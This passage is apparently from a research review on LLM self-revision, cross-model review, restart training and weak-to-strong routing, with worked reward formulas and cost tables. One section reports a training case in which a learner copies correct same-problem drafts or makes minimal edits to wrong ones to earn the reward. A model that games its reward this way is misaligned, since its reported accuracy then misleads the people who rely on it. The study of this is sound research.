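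Combining reviews made a larger difference. In the first run, two fresh-session reviews by Claude together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%), while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%), a difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0). But GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the 29 texts that allowed the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which is not a significant difference. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of using a different model from that of using a more capable one.

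The data also have serious problems. Song excluded one of the three same-session runs because 92% of its error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that created the files, so they may not have been genuine model output. With that run included, the same-session F1 falls to 24.5%. The remaining Claude reviews have no raw output to check against.

The method of matching reported errors to planted ones may have favored GPT-5.4. It relied partly on Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English, so some of their correct findings may have gone uncounted. The results also varied widely between runs, with Claude finding 56, 37 and 29 errors in its fresh-session reviews. The mixed pair's 56.7% was the highest result among the possible combinations, and the lowest was 44.7%.

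When Song repeated the comparison on public results from another benchmark, ReaLMistake, the mixed pair's advantage was only 0.5 points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.2. That test used older models and a different kind of task, so it is weak evidence against the main result.

About 70% of the reported errors did not match any planted error. Some of these may have been real errors that Claude had introduced by accident, but a reviser that acted on every report could still make many needless changes.

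Gong and colleagues directly tested the effect of changing the reviser. On the 92 BIRD questions with wrong drafts, hiding the draft from GPT-4o-mini raised accuracy by 10.9 points. Hiding it and giving the question instead to GPT-4.1-mini, which was about as accurate overall, raised accuracy by 17.4 points. Models from other companies did no better than other OpenAI models of similar ability. Across eight replacement models, a model's accuracy when working alone explained 77% of the variation in the gain.

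The choice of questions favors any model that replaces GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the drafts and had already got these questions wrong once. Another model with the same overall accuracy should do better on them, because some of its errors fall on other questions. A real system with a good detector would get the same advantage, but the result does not show that GPT-4.1-mini is better at resisting drafts.

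### Training models to abandon a bad start

Training might teach a model to recognize when it should start again. In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) first measured how hard it is for a model to recover from its own bad start. They cut off wrong solutions to mathematics problems at different points and had the model continue them. For most of these solutions, keeping just the first 20% lowered accuracy substantially compared with a fresh attempt.

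They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. The model received the beginning of one of its own solutions and could either finish it or ask to start again. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. Starting again earned an estimate of the chance of success from a fresh start:

reward = c × (1 − rᴿ) ÷ (1 − r),

where *c* is the share of continuations from other beginnings that reached the right answer, *r* is the share that asked to start again, and *R* is the maximum number of rounds, set at 5. If c is 0.4 and r is 0.3, the reward is 0.57. The model then does better to abandon any beginning that gives it less than a 57% chance of a right answer.

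The share of attempts in which models started again rose from 0.5% to over 30%. Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, average accuracy on five benchmarks was 2.7 to 5.8 points higher than with DAPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, for about the same amount of training. But with few attempts per problem, the new method could do worse than DAPO because it used some of them on restarts.

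A restart hides the abandoned reasoning from the model, much like hiding a draft from a reviser. In principle, the same reward could teach a reviser when to discard another model's draft. Wang and colleagues trained and tested each model only on its own reasoning, so it is unknown whether the skill would carry over.

Deng (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, trained Mathstral-7B on prompts that included drafts from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a smaller model with more specialized training. The most successful version paired each problem with a wrong draft for a different problem. The prompt warned that the draft might contain errors, and training rewarded correct final answers. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems on which Mathstral-7B scored 54.2% before this training.

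| Draft in the training prompt | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 70.82% |
| Wrong, for another problem | 71.98% |
| Wrong, for the same problem | 70.36% |
| Right, for another problem | 69.02% |
| Right, for the same problem | Peaked at 57.2%, then fell to about 36% |

When the learner was shown correct drafts for the same problem, it learned to copy the answer instead of solving the problem. Deng suggests that incorrect drafts for the same problem created an "anchoring trap," in which the learner made the smallest edits that would earn the reward. An unrelated draft contains nothing to copy or repair, so the learner has to solve the problem itself.

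The best version beat training without drafts by only 1.16 points, in one learner and one subject. The test prompts contained "N/A" in place of a draft, so the results show how well the model solves problems alone, not how well it revises. A model trained this way might learn to ignore good drafts as well as bad ones.

### Routing and cost

A system can also skip revision and decide which questions to send to the stronger model. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, prove that, with a limited number of calls to the strong model, the best policy is to use them where the expected gain is largest:

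gain = chance that the strong model is right − chance that the weak model's answer is right.

Neither chance is known without right answers to check against, so they approximate the gain by how often the models disagree:

score = chance that the strong model's answer differs from the weak one − chance that two strong answers differ from each other.

In the letter problem, suppose the strong model answers 624 in 80% of attempts and 312 in the other 20%. Two of its attempts then differ with probability 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32. If the weak model answered 312, the score is 0.80 − 0.32 = 0.48, which favors calling the strong model. If the weak model answered 624, the score is 0.20 − 0.32 = −0.12, and the system should keep the weak model's answer. The second term matters because when a model often disagrees with itself, its disagreement with another model is weak evidence of an error.

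The system learns to predict the score from examples of both models' answers, so it can decide about a new question without calling the strong model. When all the probabilities were estimated precisely and up to 40% of questions went to the strong model, choosing questions by this score worked better than choosing them by the exact probability that the weak answer was wrong, because that probability doesn't measure whether the strong model would do any better. But the score uses the strong model's usual answers in place of the truth, so it will favor replacing a correct weak answer when the strong model is consistently wrong.

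To compare costs, suppose illustrative prices of $0.50 per million tokens read and $2 per million written for a weak model, and $5 and $25 for a strong one. Each question has 1,000 tokens, and each draft, answer or revision has 2,000. The models disagree on 30% of questions, and a program compares their answers at no cost. When they disagree, the strong model reads the question and both answers before writing a revision. The last row assumes that a router sends 30% of questions to the strong model.

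| Arrangement | Calls to the strong model | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model answers directly | 1,000 | $55.00 |
| Strong model revises every weak draft | 1,000 | $69.50 |
| Both answer independently, strong model revises on disagreement | 1,300 | $82.00 |
| Weak model answers, router sends 30% to the strong model | 300 | $21.00 |

Plain revision costs more than a direct answer here because the strong model reads the draft and still writes a full answer. It would be cheaper only if the revision averaged fewer than 1,420 tokens, about 71% of a full answer. Having the reviser return only its changes could make the output that short, but it also commits the reviser to keeping most of the draft. The extra cost is easier to justify when the draft adds something the reviser lacks, as strong drafts did for most of the weaker revisers that Ning and colleagues tested.

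Revising only when the models disagree costs less than revising every draft if they disagree on fewer than about 13% of questions. It always costs more than using the strong model's direct answers, because the strong model has to answer every question before any revision. In this example, it costs an extra $27, which is worthwhile only if revision improves enough of the answers to the 300 questions where the models disagree.

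Suppose that the strong model is right on 200 of those questions, the weak model on 60 and neither on 40. If the strong model revised its answers at the rates Li and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B on MedQA, its total would fall from 200 right to about 133 after seeing the weak model's answer and reasoning, or 184 after seeing only the answer. Either way, the system would cost more than keeping the strong model's original answers and get fewer right. A stronger reviser might do better than Qwen3-4B, but even if it corrected its answers on 80% of the questions that only the weak model got right, it would have to keep at least 76% of its own right answers to break even.
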